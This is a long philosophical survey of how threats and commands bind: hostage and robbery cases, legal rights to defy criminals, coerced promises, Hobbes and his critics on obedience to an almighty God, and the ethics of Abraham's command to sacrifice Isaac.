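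This explanation works better for ALLEY than for HOSTAGE. Suppose an intentional killing counts double. In HOSTAGE, the woman's death counts double, but if you refuse, the villain will intentionally kill fifty people. If their deaths count double too, the balance is still fifty to one. Bazargan could reply that the extra weight applies only to deaths you cause, and refusing would not cause the hostages' deaths. But the argument for counting the villain's intentions was that everyone has a reason to prevent intentional killings of innocent people, whoever commits them, and that reason applies to the hostages too.

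In HOSTAGE 2, if the police hold back and the robber drives off with the money, that is about as clear a case of evil succeeding as there can be. Yet Bazargan adds no extra weight here, because the police do not cause the robbery by failing to stop it. The police may still have the freedom to resist being used, but it makes a difference only when the two harms are close.

A simpler explanation is that the robber gets what she wanted, and she and others learn that taking hostages works. On this view, the people who give in should worry about future hostages. That could be a strong reason to refuse, and judges have relied on it.

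### The right to defy criminal demands

In *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands*, Volokh (2022) considers a case in which Craig threatens violence unless Danielle does what he wants, and bystanders may get hurt if she defies him. He contrasts two approaches to what the law should require of her.

Volokh calls one approach immediate pragmatism. On this approach, Craig's threat is an unfortunate fact that puts bystanders at risk. They have a right not to face unreasonable danger, so Danielle must try to reduce the risk, even though she is innocent and this limits her liberty. On the other approach, which Volokh favours, everyone has a right to act lawfully without obeying criminals. The law should not add its own penalties to Craig's, which would also encourage more people to behave like him. The bystanders therefore have no claim on Danielle that would require her to obey.

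Immediate pragmatism is close to the argument about threats, and the Supreme Court of Hawaii reasoned similarly in Touchette v. Ganal (1996). Mabel Ganal had an affair with David Touchette and left her husband, Orlando, to live with her parents. Orlando broke into their house, murdered her parents, and injured Mabel and the Ganals' son. He then drove to the Touchette family's home, blocked the doors and set it on fire, killing four people and severely injuring a fifth. David was not there. His sister sued Mabel, alleging that she had provoked Orlando by flaunting the affair and telling him that David was the better lover. The court held that Mabel had a duty not to create an unreasonable risk that Orlando would harm others, and let the case proceed without deciding whether she had broken that duty. Her home insurance later covered a six-figure settlement.

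Orlando had not told Mabel to do anything, so Volokh has to treat his jealousy as an implied demand. The case is also an awkward test of defiance, because taunting a distraught husband could seem cruel even if he were harmless. The Supreme Court of Alaska took the opposite view in Hurn v. Greenway (2013), after a jealous man shot his wife and two other people. One of the other two, a woman who survived, had danced with his wife and teased him. The court refused to hold her liable, partly because the same reasoning would make abused women responsible for their abusers' violence.

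McBrayer v. Governors Ridge is a clearer case. Daniel McBrayer owned an abortion clinic in a Georgia office park, and in May 2012 someone firebombed it. Neighbouring owners sued him for nuisance, partly because they feared another attack, and a jury awarded them $1.5 million. In 2021, the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed the verdict. The judges reasoned that if a lawful clinic was a nuisance in an office park zoned for medical practices, it could not properly operate anywhere. They added that the same rule would threaten gun shops, synagogues, mosques and Black churches.

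Volokh, who had filed a brief urging the court to reverse, thinks the decision rests partly on something like a right to defy. But the court had other grounds too. It noted that Georgia law may limit this kind of liability to cases involving people whom a business can control, and it stressed that there had been only one attack. Volokh wonders whether the court's reasoning would apply after several attacks.

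His argument from incentives compares rats with arsonists. If a business attracts rats that overrun the neighbours' land, the law may make it close or move without encouraging the rats. But if a clinic has to close because arsonists threaten it, arsonists have a reason to threaten more clinics. After the $1.5 million verdict, the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue called the case a template and urged other office parks to sue. It did not call for violence, but the neighbours' claim depended largely on violence that had already happened.

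The Supreme Court of California used the same argument in a 1997 case against Kentucky Fried Chicken, holding that a shopkeeper has no duty to give money to an armed robber in order to protect customers. Three of the seven judges dissented. One objected that the majority's rule never requires a business to put its customers' safety ahead of its property, even when the property is trivial and many customers are in danger. Critics have pointed out that the till may have held about $150.

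Volokh admits that robbers may not know the law, and that a clerk facing a gun is unlikely to be thinking about it. He expects incentives to matter more to kidnappers and ransomware gangs, who plan ahead. Incentives matter much less if nobody will hear how you responded and the threatener will not try again. (Decision theorists study the general policy of refusing threats.) Refusing a robber to deter robberies next year may also get a customer shot today. Volokh therefore relies at least as much on dignity as on incentives. He thinks having to obey a criminal is a serious loss of liberty even when the criminal wants only $150.

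He recognises some limits. Danielle may not show up with a new lover hoping that Craig will attack her and give her an excuse to shoot him. A company that has sold ransom insurance has given up its right not to pay. Volokh is unsure whether people who defy threats should have to pay for guards or stronger doors to protect their visitors. Such a duty would let criminals impose large costs even on people who don't obey them. But he rejects an exception for small demands, and one that would let juries decide whether each act of defiance was reasonable.

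All this concerns legal duties. Volokh grants that people may feel morally obliged to give in, especially to protect their children, but says the law should not require it. The distinction matters for the KFC case because a law that never requires anyone to obey robbers may save lives overall, while a cashier who lets a robber shoot a customer over $150 may still have acted very badly. So the legal right to refuse does not refute the premise that refusing can be a moral failure. The argument from incentives challenges that premise better. If giving in to the villain today means that she takes more hostages tomorrow, you have duties to both today's hostages and tomorrow's, and refusing may be the right choice.

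### Promises made under threat

A threatener who cannot get what he wants on the spot may demand a promise. In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang imagines a mugger whose victim has no money on her. He threatens to kill her unless she promises to post him some tomorrow. He is about to leave the country for good, so he will not be able to harm her later. She promises, and he lets her go. The question is whether she now owes him the money.

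Hobbes thought that promises made under threat are binding. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he argues that a man who promises an enemy a ransom for his life has made a contract and received his side of it. Fear does not cancel the contract, he says, because a person may bind himself out of fear to do anything he could lawfully have done anyway. Even in a settled state, he argues, someone who promises money to a thief must pay unless the civil law releases him. Hobbes had a wider reason to hold this view, since he thought that people submit to governments out of fear.

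Chwang thinks that coerced promises have no moral force, meaning that the promise adds no moral reason to do the promised act, though there may be other reasons to do it. We value promising because it lets people take on obligations by their own choice, and the mugger has forced this one on his victim. Chwang compares promising to consent. If someone threatens a patient until he agrees to an operation, his agreement does not give the surgeon permission to operate. But a promise does bind when someone makes it because of bad luck rather than a threat. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar and promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for some orange juice owes the money.

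If Chwang is right, victims may be worse off, because a mugger who knows that his victim's word is worthless may decide to shoot her. Chwang replies that the mugger may equally well give up and walk away. And if we enforced coerced promises when the stakes were high enough, muggers would have a reason to raise the stakes.

Surrender seems to be a counterexample, because many people think a defeated army that promises to lay down its arms for good should keep its word. Chwang replies that the promise binds only if the victor had a right to keep fighting until it had annihilated the loser. Nazi Germany had no such right against France, so the French Resistance broke no binding promise. A victor with that right is offering not to do something it could permissibly do, so Chwang counts the loser's promise as binding and not coerced.

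This distinction narrows the gap between Chwang and Hobbes. Hobbes held that where there is no government, everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. If so, an enemy who spares you gives up something he was entitled to take, and Chwang could agree that you owe the ransom. But under a government, a thief has no right to your life, so Hobbes has to rely on his claim that fear does not cancel agreements. The case of the patient who agrees to surgery under threat is a strong reason to doubt that claim.

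Someone who has made a coerced promise may still have good reason to keep it. Suppose Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Chwang thinks Bill has a moral reason to help because Charlie is innocently relying on him. Similarly, prisoners of war who are released on a promise of ransom have a reason to pay the captor for the sake of future prisoners, because captors may stop releasing prisoners if the ransoms never come.

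### What greater power changes

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that making a threat is a way of using power over the victim, and lists conditions that make threats credible. The threatener must be able to do the harm, and the victim must have no easy way to escape it, prevent it or retaliate. A pickpocket who announces that he is about to take your wallet fails the second condition, because the warning helps you guard it. If the threat is conditional, there must also be some reason to expect the threatener to hold back if the victim complies.

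A far more powerful agent easily meets the conditions about ability and escape, since its victims might be helpless even if it announced exactly what it was going to do. But they may have less reason to trust it to spare them if they comply. An ordinary kidnapper who kills hostages after collecting the ransom will find it harder to collect the next one, whereas an agent that can take whatever it wants has less need of a reputation for keeping its word. So greater power supports the premise that the agent can severely harm people who refuse, but not the premise that it will spare those who comply.

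A more powerful threatener can also do more harm, which can strengthen duties to third parties. Someone who would refuse to kill one person to save fifty might hesitate to refuse if the number were fifty million. If the demand is for a thousand dollars and the threat is to a whole city, the case for paying is very strong unless paying would encourage further threats. That risk may also grow with the threatener's power. Police can deter kidnappers by arresting them, but if nobody can arrest the threatener, refusing to pay may be the only deterrent.

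On Bazargan's account of liability, whether the people you harm by complying may act against you depends on whether they can act against the coercer instead. This is harsh, because the more powerful she is, the less likely they are to be able to stop her or hold her accountable, and the more likely it is that you will have to answer to them.

None of this means that you owe the duty to the villain, and she does not pass the test of being able to waive it. She can end your duty to pay by calling off her threat, but only because that removes the danger. Suppose she tells you that you are free to keep your money, but that she will still shoot the hostage if you do. You would still have a duty to pay. If you refuse and the hostage dies, his family may have a complaint against you, but the villain does not, because she chose to kill him.

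Some people who make threats are owed something. White mentions a coach who threatens to make her players run laps if they are late, and the players may well owe it to her to be on time. But they would owe her this even if they were all stronger than her. Hobbes's captive owes his captor a ransom because he promised it, and the captor's strength only explains why the captive made the promise. Hobbes did think that power alone could give someone a right to obedience, but only if it was irresistible, as he thought God's was.

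## Commands from an almighty God

Nobody can escape from an almighty God or stop him from carrying out a threat. Believers usually have other reasons to obey him, such as that he made them and wants what is best for them. Hobbes set those reasons aside and based the obligation to obey God on God's power alone.

### Irresistible power

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes starts by claiming that nature gives everyone a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. This right is a liberty, meaning that people do no wrong by exercising it, but nobody has to cooperate with them. People had to give up this unlimited right because they are roughly equal in strength and would have destroyed one another if they had all insisted on it. But a man so strong that everyone else together could not resist him would have had no reason to give up his right, so he would still have it. Hobbes thinks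 God is in that position.

Hobbes accepts that God's power gives him a right to hurt people who have done nothing wrong. His example is Job, a righteous man who loses his children, his wealth and his health. Job's friends assume he must have sinned, and Job insists he has not. When God speaks, he accuses Job of nothing. He asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and he rebukes the friends. Hobbes takes the question to mean that God is appealing to his power to justify what he did to Job. But Job would have to answer that he was not there and has little idea how the world works. So perhaps God means that Job knows too little to judge him, which could be true even if God were not all-powerful.

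A right to rule does not by itself give anyone a duty to obey. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that our duty to obey God comes from our weakness. It cannot come from a contract, because God's right to rule does not. A weaker person who despairs of resisting a stronger one has no choice but to yield, and Hobbes counts this as a kind of natural obligation. In Hart's terms, such weakness leaves us obliged to obey, as a gunman's victim is, but does not give us an obligation to obey.

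In a note, Hobbes asks doubters to imagine two omnipotent beings. He says neither would have to obey the other, and concludes that we have to obey God because we are not omnipotent. At most, this shows that an omnipotent being could not have such a duty. Lacking omnipotence could be necessary for the duty without creating it, just as lacking immunity to measles is necessary for catching it but does not cause the infection.

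Hobbes returned to the subject nine years later in *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He again derives God's right from his power, and now expressly rejects the idea that we owe obedience out of gratitude. God rules "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent". God's natural laws are fairly mild. They require justice, mercy and humility towards other people, which Hobbes thinks reason would recommend anyway, and some honour for God. Someone who obeyed this God purely out of fear would therefore mostly behave decently.

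### The missing covenant

*Leviathan* raises a problem about where the duty to obey God could come from. Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, points out that Hobbes there treats obligations as something people take on voluntarily. Subjects take on a duty to obey a king by making a covenant, which transfers to him their right to govern themselves. They can't do this with God, because he already has the right to rule them and they have nothing left to transfer. (Hobbes does think that God made a covenant with Abraham, but it applied to only one nation.)

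Byron concludes that God's right to command means only that God does nothing wrong by commanding, not that anyone has a duty to obey. Similarly, on Hobbes's view, a king who condemns a subject to death acts within his rights, but the subject has no duty to submit, since nobody can promise away the right to defend his own life. Byron also notes that neither the English nor the Latin text of *Leviathan* contains the claim that weakness obliges us. He takes this to show that Hobbes had given it up.

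Byron suggests instead that people become God's subjects by acknowledging that he governs the world. They can do this by praying, worshipping or swearing an oath, which he argues includes a promise to obey. Atheists, and deists who think that God made the world and then left it alone, have made no such promise, so they have no duty to obey God's laws as laws. Byron adds, however, that it would be irrational to choose to be the enemy of an omnipotent being.

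Byron acknowledges that this is a reconstruction, because Hobbes never explains how people submit to God. Hobbes may also have left the claim out without withdrawing it, and the chapter in *Leviathan* still says that people should worship God by the rules that reason gives the weak for honouring the powerful. But if Byron is right, even Hobbes ended up thinking that the promise creates the obligation, and that God's power is a good reason to make it but does not itself oblige. Even Chwang might count this promise as binding, since on Hobbes's view God has a right to do the harm that people fear from him.

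### Cudworth's regress and Clarke's devil

Ralph Cudworth, a Cambridge philosopher and clergyman and a contemporary of Hobbes, thought that a command could create an obligation only if there was already a duty to obey whoever gave it. His argument appears in *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published long after his death, in 1731. Suppose a king's first law is that everyone must obey his laws. If his subjects already had a duty to obey him, the law is pointless. If they did not, they have no duty to obey this law either. So the duty to obey must exist before any law. Cudworth thinks the same is true of God, who could not make it right for creatures to obey him by commanding it if it were not right already.

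Cudworth compares commands with promises. My promise to do something binds me because justice requires people to keep their word, and promising brings the act under that requirement. The words have no power of their own to bind me. Enoch's account of commands is much the same.

In Chapter V of his *True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678), Cudworth uses this argument against Hobbes. Without a prior duty to obey, he says, authority is "nothing but meer Will and Force". If only fear of punishment obliged people to obey the law, those who could expect to get away with a crime would be free to commit it, and any successful rebellion would be just.

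These consequences are awkward for a defender of kings, but less so for someone defending only God's authority, because nobody can expect to disobey an omnipotent being unpunished or rebel against it successfully. Hobbes could also answer the argument about the king's first law. He bases our duty to obey God on our weakness and God's strength, which preceded any command, rather than on a command itself. To answer this, Cudworth needs to show that being weaker than someone is the wrong kind of fact to create a duty.

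In Proposition I of his 1705 lectures on natural religion, Samuel Clarke supposes that the devil had absolute power and used it to make the world as miserable as possible. Clarke argues that if power were the measure of right, the devil's government would be as just as God's, and nobody would have any more reason to complain of it. He concedes that people would have to submit to the devil, but denies that this would make the devil's rule right.

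Hobbes could accept the conclusion Clarke draws from his view without contradicting himself, since he already says that God would do no wrong by killing the innocent and could say the same of an omnipotent devil. But hardly anyone believes that torturing the whole world would be blameless if the torturer were strong enough, and anyone who thinks it would be wrong has to reject Hobbes's premise that everyone starts with a right to do anything.

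In reply to the case of the two omnipotent beings, Clarke grants that neither would have to obey the other's arbitrary commands, because only creatures who depend on a creator have that duty. But each would still have to be just and truthful. These duties do not come from weakness, so more power could not release anyone from them.

### Geach on the insanity of defiance

Cudworth and Clarke hold that God's commands bind us only because some things are right independently of them. Other philosophers go further and conclude that his commands make no essential difference to morality. Their argument is a modern form of the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether pious acts are pious because they please the gods, or please the gods because they are pious. If what God commands is not right, his commanding it gives us no moral reason to do it, though disobeying may be dangerous.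 If it is right, God commanded it because it was already right.

The Catholic philosopher Peter Geach (1969), in *The Moral Law and the Law of God*, calls this argument a sophistry and sides with Euthyphro. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer who had killed another man. The father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and forgot about him, and he died of hunger and cold. Socrates tries to confuse Euthyphro, but Euthyphro keeps returning to the thought that the gods must hate such a killing, whoever did it, and Geach thinks he was right to be afraid.

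But Geach thinks people can know that some things are wrong without God telling them. He argues that we know, and must know, that lying is bad before we hear from any god, because a revelation from a god who had no objection to lying would be worthless. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes rejected traditional religion because its stories made the gods liars and cheats, and Geach argues that nobody could have a reason to trust what such gods revealed.

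According to Geach, God adds a reason never to do certain things, however much good they would do. He thinks the only rational answer to "Why shouldn't I?" names something the questioner wants and will not get by doing it. Appealing to duty is no answer, since training can make people feel that almost anything is their duty. He imagines a young Nazi who keeps machine-gunning refugees until he bleeds to death, because he thinks he must. Geach prefers Philippa Foot's argument that people need virtues such as honesty and courage in order to live well. But her argument does not show that an honest person should refuse to lie when a lie would save the country. Someone could reasonably ask such a person whether their own integrity is the only thing that matters.

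Geach believes God's law fills this gap. Everyone can see that lying is generally a bad practice, and that people are poor judges of when to make exceptions in their own favour. He argues that God announces a complete ban on lying through this knowledge, even to people who do not believe in him. In the same way, a driver learns the rule from a No Parking sign even if he thinks a neighbour put it up. The step from "generally bad" to "never allowed" is doubtful, because a God who knew people make bad exceptions might still permit a few obvious ones, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

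Geach calls it "insane" to ask why one should obey a prohibition from God. He argues that it made sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus, because Zeus had not made Prometheus and had only limited power over him. Defying an almighty God, by contrast, is like trying to cheat a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows what you are up to. Geach also rules out disobeying for the sake of other people, because any good we hoped to do for them would have to come through God.

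Geach admits that this is "plain power-worship", but argues that worshipping the supreme power does not lead people to cringe before dictators. A dictator can do nothing to us unless God allows it, so people who truly fear God have no reason to fear anybody else. This may well be how some martyrs found their courage, but it shows only that they will not cringe before other people, not whether they are cringing before God. Geach answers that the right kind of fear takes away even the wish to disobey, whereas servile fear only stops people from acting on it. A critic could reply that a prisoner who has lost even the wish to escape is not obviously less servile than one who still has it.

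Geach claims that defying God is insane, not that obeying God is our supreme moral duty. Insanity is a failure of reason, so in the argument about threats, his claim would support only the conclusion that refusal is imprudent.

Even this weaker conclusion doesn't follow from God's power alone. Fear of God gives people a reason to obey only if they know what he wants and he treats the obedient better than the disobedient. An almighty being who enjoyed deceiving us could promise to reward obedience and then punish it. Geach's own remarks about lying gods explain why we could not rely on such a being's word. So Geach has to assume that God is truthful as well as almighty.

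### Mill's refusal

John Stuart Mill was prepared to defy a God who was almighty but not good. In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), he wrote that he would not call any being good who was not good in the sense in which people are good. If such a being could send him to hell for this, "to hell I will go". Humanists UK's *John Stuart Mill* gives the passage. Mill was attacking Henry Mansel, a theologian who, as Mill read him, thought that God's goodness might be of a different kind from ours and might conflict with human morality. (Mansel defended himself in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned*.)

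Mill refused to praise an unjust God for a virtue it lacked, because he thought such praise would be false. He could still do most of what that God told him to do, just as a mugger's victim can hand over her wallet without calling the mugger honest.

If rationality means avoiding the worst outcome for oneself, Mill was irrational, since hell is worse than a dishonest compliment. But Geach asks what a person wants, and some people want to avoid lying more than they want to be safe. Geach objects that we cannot get anything good by defying God. Mill expected nothing to come of his refusal, but he wanted not to call an evil being good, and refusing would achieve that. God could damage Mill's mind until he said the words, but that would not mean he had given in. The comparison with the mortgaged business does not fit either, because Mill was not trying to cheat anyone and fully expected the punishment.

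Geach himself admires Eleazar, a scribe in the second book of Maccabees, who chose to die rather than break God's law, although he expected only the gloomy underworld of Sheol. The two cases differ, because Eleazar thought God was on his side and Mill could not have thought so. But if it can be sane to accept a terrible fate rather than do something one believes is forbidden, it is hard to see why it must be insane to accept one rather than lie. It is easier to doubt that Mill would have kept to his decision, since few people who promise to endure endless torture have any idea what they are promising.

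Mill's position would be much weaker if the being threatened to send someone else to hell. Mill was a utilitarian, and letting another person suffer forever to keep one's own speech honest is very hard to defend on utilitarian grounds. He would then be in much the same position as the person in Bazargan's hostage case, except that saying a few false words is far less serious than killing someone.

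### Gratitude, goodness and authority

Hobbes rejects gratitude as the basis of God's rule, and Geach agrees that gratitude alone would not justify unreserved obedience. Richard Swinburne gives gratitude much more weight. In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), he argues that children have some duty to do what their parents ask because of what their parents have given them, and that people owe God more because they depend on him for everything. He also thinks that God owns the world he made and may therefore decide how people use it.

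The argument from gratitude does not depend on the benefactor's strength, since a grown woman may owe a great deal to a frail father. But such debts have limits. Paying for her education does not entitle her father to choose her husband, and a person whom God had made only to suffer would have little to thank God for. Swinburne accepts that God could not give us a duty to do something necessarily wrong.

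Robert Adams appeals to God's goodness. In *A Modified Divine Command Theory of Ethical Wrongness* (1973), he connected wrongness with the commands of a loving God, and said that if God commanded cruelty for its own sake, it would not be wrong to disobey. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), he argued that obligations arise from what others require of us within relationships, and that we have more reason to comply if the relationship and the person making the requirement are good. This offers a way out of the Euthyphro dilemma, because God's commands can create obligations without deciding what is good. An act can be good without being obligatory. It would be good to give a kidney to a stranger, for instance, but most people think that nobody has to.

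One difficulty for theories of this sort is that torturing people for fun seems wrong whether or not anyone has forbidden it. In *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Philip Quinn's collected papers, Roberts calls this the most troubling objection to Quinn's theory that acts are required because, and only because, God commands them. Quinn named the objection after Cudworth and suggested two replies. A defender of the theory could accept that even torture would not have been wrong if God had not made it so, or could say that some obligations do not depend on God's commands. The second reply is much easier to believe, but it concedes much of the objection.

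Mark Murphy doubts that God automatically has authority over us. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), he distinguishes the claim that we always have decisive reason to do what God commands from the claim that the commands themselves are the reason. God's knowledge and goodness might guarantee that he only tells us to do what we already ought to do, and his power lets him change the consequences of disobedience. God would then be pointing out reasons, or triggering them as Enoch's grocer does. Neither shows that he can create an obligation just by issuing a command. Murphy thinks that people have good reason to place themselves under God's authority, and that they come under it by doing so. This is close to the position Byron thinks Hobbes reached, although Hobbes's subjects submit mainly out of fear.

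### Worship and moral autonomy

James Rachels thought that no being could have the kind of authority that believers attribute to God. In *God and Moral Autonomy*, he compares worship to the ceremony in which a prince kneels before the queen and swears loyalty to her. The words and gestures matter less than the role the prince accepts. People who worship God accept the role of his children, and with it an unlimited duty to obey. Rachels also takes "God" to be a title, like "king". Anyone who gives a being that title recognises its unlimited claim on their obedience, so a believer who sets her own judgment against God's has stopped treating him as God.

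James Rachels argues that if any being is God, it must be a fitting object of worship. But worship, he says, requires people to abandon their role as autonomous moral agents, who do what they themselves judge to be right. He concludes that no being could be a fitting object of worship, so there cannot be a God.

Rachels rules out deciding in advance to follow someone's directions whatever they turn out to be, even when they clearly conflict with one's own conscience. He does not object to taking advice, or even to following it blindly on occasion. Someone who lacks the time or knowledge to decide for herself may trust an adviser, as Viehoff's airline passenger trusts the doctor.

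The obvious reply is that a perfectly good God would never command anything wrong. Rachels answers that we cannot know that a being is perfectly good without judging, among other things, whether its commands are right. If a command seems clearly wrong to us, we have reason to doubt that it came from God. Others say that sin has corrupted our consciences, so we should trust God instead. But they have still made one moral judgment of their own, that whatever this being requires is right.

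Rachels's opponents can also use that last point. If deciding whom to trust is itself a moral judgment, a person can obey God and still think for herself, provided she obeys because she has good reason to believe he is wiser and better than she is.

In *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, Quinn (1975) argues that Rachels's argument is unsound. According to Roberts, Quinn begins by pointing out that God might issue no commands, or only commands that a conscientious person could accept. Rachels had anticipated this and replied that a worshipper is still committed to giving up her autonomy if God demanded it. Quinn answers that a morally perfect being could not command just anything.

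Quinn also distinguishes doubting whether to obey God from doubting whether a command came from God. A soldier who checks that an order is not a forgery can still be completely obedient to his commander. Likewise, a believer who refuses to do something terrible because she thinks God cannot have commanded it has put no condition on her obedience to God. If she instead decides that the command is God's and that her own sense of right and wrong has misled her, Quinn thinks she has made this judgment for herself too.

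The distinction is sound, but it leaves the believer with a difficult choice. If she rejects every command that conflicts with her conscience, like a soldier who dismisses every order he dislikes as a forgery, God's commands can never correct her. If she accepts some of them, she needs evidence that they come from God, and it must be stronger than her confidence that the acts are wrong. Modest evidence might be enough for a command to fast or give away money, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would be enough for a command to kill a child. In a later paper, Quinn wrote that if he ever seemed to receive a divine command that conflicted with an absolute moral duty, he would always conclude, unlike Abraham, that it had not come from God. He added that this might only show how far an incredulous culture had limited his imagination.

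## Abraham and the voice that orders a killing

The command Quinn had in mind comes from Genesis 22. God has promised Abraham many descendants through his son Isaac, born to Abraham's wife Sarah in her old age. Then God tells Abraham to take Isaac to the land of Moriah and burn him as an offering. On the way up the hill, Isaac carries the wood and asks where the animal for the sacrifice is, and Abraham answers that God will provide one. He ties Isaac up, lays him on the altar and takes the knife. An angel calls out to stop him, and Abraham sacrifices a ram instead. God then blesses him for his obedience.

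Palmquist and Rudisill (2009) explain in *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct* that in the Koran the order comes in a dream, and the son is usually thought to be Ishmael. Abraham tells his son about the dream, and the son answers that he should do as God commands. Telling him makes Abraham more honest, but few people would let a father kill his son because the son had agreed to it.

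Abraham hears an order to kill from someone he believes to be far wiser and better than he is, whereas nobody thought Bazargan's hostage-taker was wise. Kretzmann, in *Abraham, Isaac, and Euthyphro*, rejects the reading that Abraham obeyed simply because he feared punishment or hoped for a reward. He argues that a good God would hardly bless a man for thinking that way, and that letting prudence settle such a stark moral question is itself immoral. It is harder to say whether the order could make the killing right, or give Abraham good reason to believe it was.

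### Kant's reply to the voice

Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he argues that nobody could know that God was speaking to them, because we can sense only finite things. Palmquist and Rudisill compare this to looking along two railway lines, one a thousand miles long and the other endless, which look the same from where you stand. Similarly, a voice may seem greater than anything in nature and still not be God's.

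But Kant thinks we can sometimes know that a voice is not God's, because God would not order anything contrary to the moral law. He says Abraham should have answered, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain," and added that he was not certain the apparition was God and never could be, even if its voice rang down from heaven.

Kant says something similar about an inquisitor who wants to put a heretic to death. Bernard (2015), in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, quotes Kant asking whether the inquisitor was sure enough of the revealed doctrine, "and also of its meaning", to kill someone over it. So a person might be right about who is speaking and still misunderstand the message. Erkan Balcı (2022), in *Robert Adams'ın İlahi Emir Teorisinin Hz. İbrahim'in Hikayesi Üzerinden Analizi*, reports that some Muslim thinkers have said this of Abraham. The theologian Abd al-Jabbar held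 that God had not commanded the killing and that Abraham acted on a mistaken belief. The mystic Ibn Arabi thought Abraham should have taken the dream to be about sacrificing his own self.

Kant's argument implies that Abraham, like the believer in Quinn's discussion, should refuse if he is surer that the killing is wrong than that the voice is God's and that he has understood it. He does not have to be certain of either. The argument also does not depend on Kant's separate objection to letting anyone else's will decide what is right.

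The argument is less reliable when the hearer's moral beliefs are bad. A slave owner who was certain that helping runaways was theft could have used Kant's rule to dismiss a voice that told him to help one. Kant would say that the man had no right to be certain, but the man would have felt certain anyway. The prohibition on killing one's own child is about as secure as a moral belief can be, so this worry does little to help Abraham, though it matters more for orders that violate local custom.

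### Kierkegaard's believer

Søren Kierkegaard published *Fear and Trembling* in 1843 under the name Johannes de Silentio. Its narrator agrees with Kant that in ethical terms Abraham was going to murder Isaac, but adds that in religious terms he was going to sacrifice him. The narrator thinks faith requires us to take both descriptions seriously.

He contrasts Abraham with tragic heroes such as Agamemnon, who in Greek legend kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Other Greeks may be horrified, but they can see why he did it. Abraham's act would save nobody. Only a duty to God that sets ethics aside for a higher purpose could justify it. Kierkegaard calls this a "teleological suspension of the ethical". In the chapter *Is There Such a Thing as a Teleological Suspension of the Ethical?*, the narrator concludes that Abraham is "either a murderer or a believer". Whittaker's *The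 Suspension of The Ethical in Fear and Trembling* quotes a similar line, that if faith does not make Abraham's willingness to kill holy, we should condemn him as we would anyone else.

The narrator admires Abraham but says he cannot understand him. He also says that faith acts "by virtue of the absurd". Adams (1990), in *The Knight of Faith*, argues that in the early part of *Fear and Trembling* this phrase mainly refers to a practical paradox, though it can sound like an instruction to believe nonsense. The paradox is that Abraham has to give Isaac up completely and still be ready to take him back with joy.

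Kierkegaard's account of what faith demands may be right, but it gives little help to someone who hears a voice and wants to know whether to obey it. According to *Modern Perspectives on Faith*, which compares Kant with Kierkegaard, nobody could rationally justify an absolute duty to God or explain it to other people. But a deluded father could not justify himself to others either. Whether Abraham is a believer or a murderer depends on whether God really spoke, and Kierkegaard offers no test for that.

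### Three claims that cannot all be true

Robert Adams, who ties obligation to the commands of a loving God, set out Abraham's problem in *Finite and Infinite Goods*. Erkan Balcı gives Adams's three claims roughly as follows.

1. If God commands me to do something, it is not morally wrong for me to do it.
2. God commands me to kill my son.
3. It is morally wrong for me to kill my son.

Any two of these imply that the other is false, so Abraham has to give one up.

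Thomas Aquinas denied that killing Isaac would be wrong. He thought that God is the lord of life and death, and that someone who kills an innocent person at God's command sins no more than God does. Anyone who accepts this can't also hold that killing an innocent child is wrong no matter who orders it. Aquinas also has to assume that if God may end a life, God may order a father to end it. Even if God would do no wrong by letting Isaac die of a fever, it does not obviously follow that Abraham may kill him at God's command.

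Kant and Adams give up the claim that God issued the command. This is easy if Abraham has heard the voice once, in a dream. It is much harder if he has trusted the voice for decades, because he then has to explain why he should stop now. To agree with Kant and Adams, people who honour Abraham for obeying would also have to say that he made a terrible mistake, or that the story is not literally true.

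Quinn (2002), in *Obligation, divine commands and Abraham's dilemma*, argues that Adams has not shown that this solution is better than accepting that the killing would not be wrong. Quinn thinks that if God is as far beyond human understanding as Adams says, we should expect at least a few of his commands to shock us. Adams (2002), in *Responses*, agrees that a real command could contradict moral beliefs we hold. But he points out that if we might be blind when we reject a prophet who calls for human sacrifice, the prophet might be blind too, and that we would still have nothing better to go on than our own sense of what is good.

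Adams's theory seems to imply that if a loving God really commanded a human sacrifice, people would be obliged to carry it out. Adams thinks it wisest not to decide in advance whether we should. If we were in that position, he says, perhaps we should start by arguing with God, as Abraham did when God planned to destroy Sodom.

Giving up the first claim seems to mean that God is not good, since he commands something wrong. Kretzmann's reading avoids this. He thinks Abraham believed that God had given the order, that God was good and worthy of obedience, that killing Isaac would be horribly wrong, and that God would not let him do it. These beliefs are consistent if the order is a test. Genesis gives some support for this reading, since Abraham tells his servants that he and Isaac will both come back. Palmquist and Rudisill add that Abraham pleaded for the wicked people of Sodom but not for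 his own son, which would be strange if he expected Isaac to die.

On this reading, everything depends on God stepping in. Kretzmann admits it would have been "sensible as well as decent" for Abraham to plan to put the knife down if no reprieve came. But he thinks Abraham trusted God unconditionally, and that this is why later writers called Abraham a hero of faith.

Willard-Kyle, in *Abraham, Isaac, and the Toxin*, compares Abraham's situation to a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at ten in the morning, you intend to drink a toxin at noon. The toxin would make you miserable for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money. By noon you will already have won or lost the money, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin, and knowing this makes it very hard to form the intention. Similarly, if Abraham expects God to relent on seeing that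 he intends to kill Isaac, he has a reason to intend the killing but no reason to carry it out, so perhaps he could not really have intended it.

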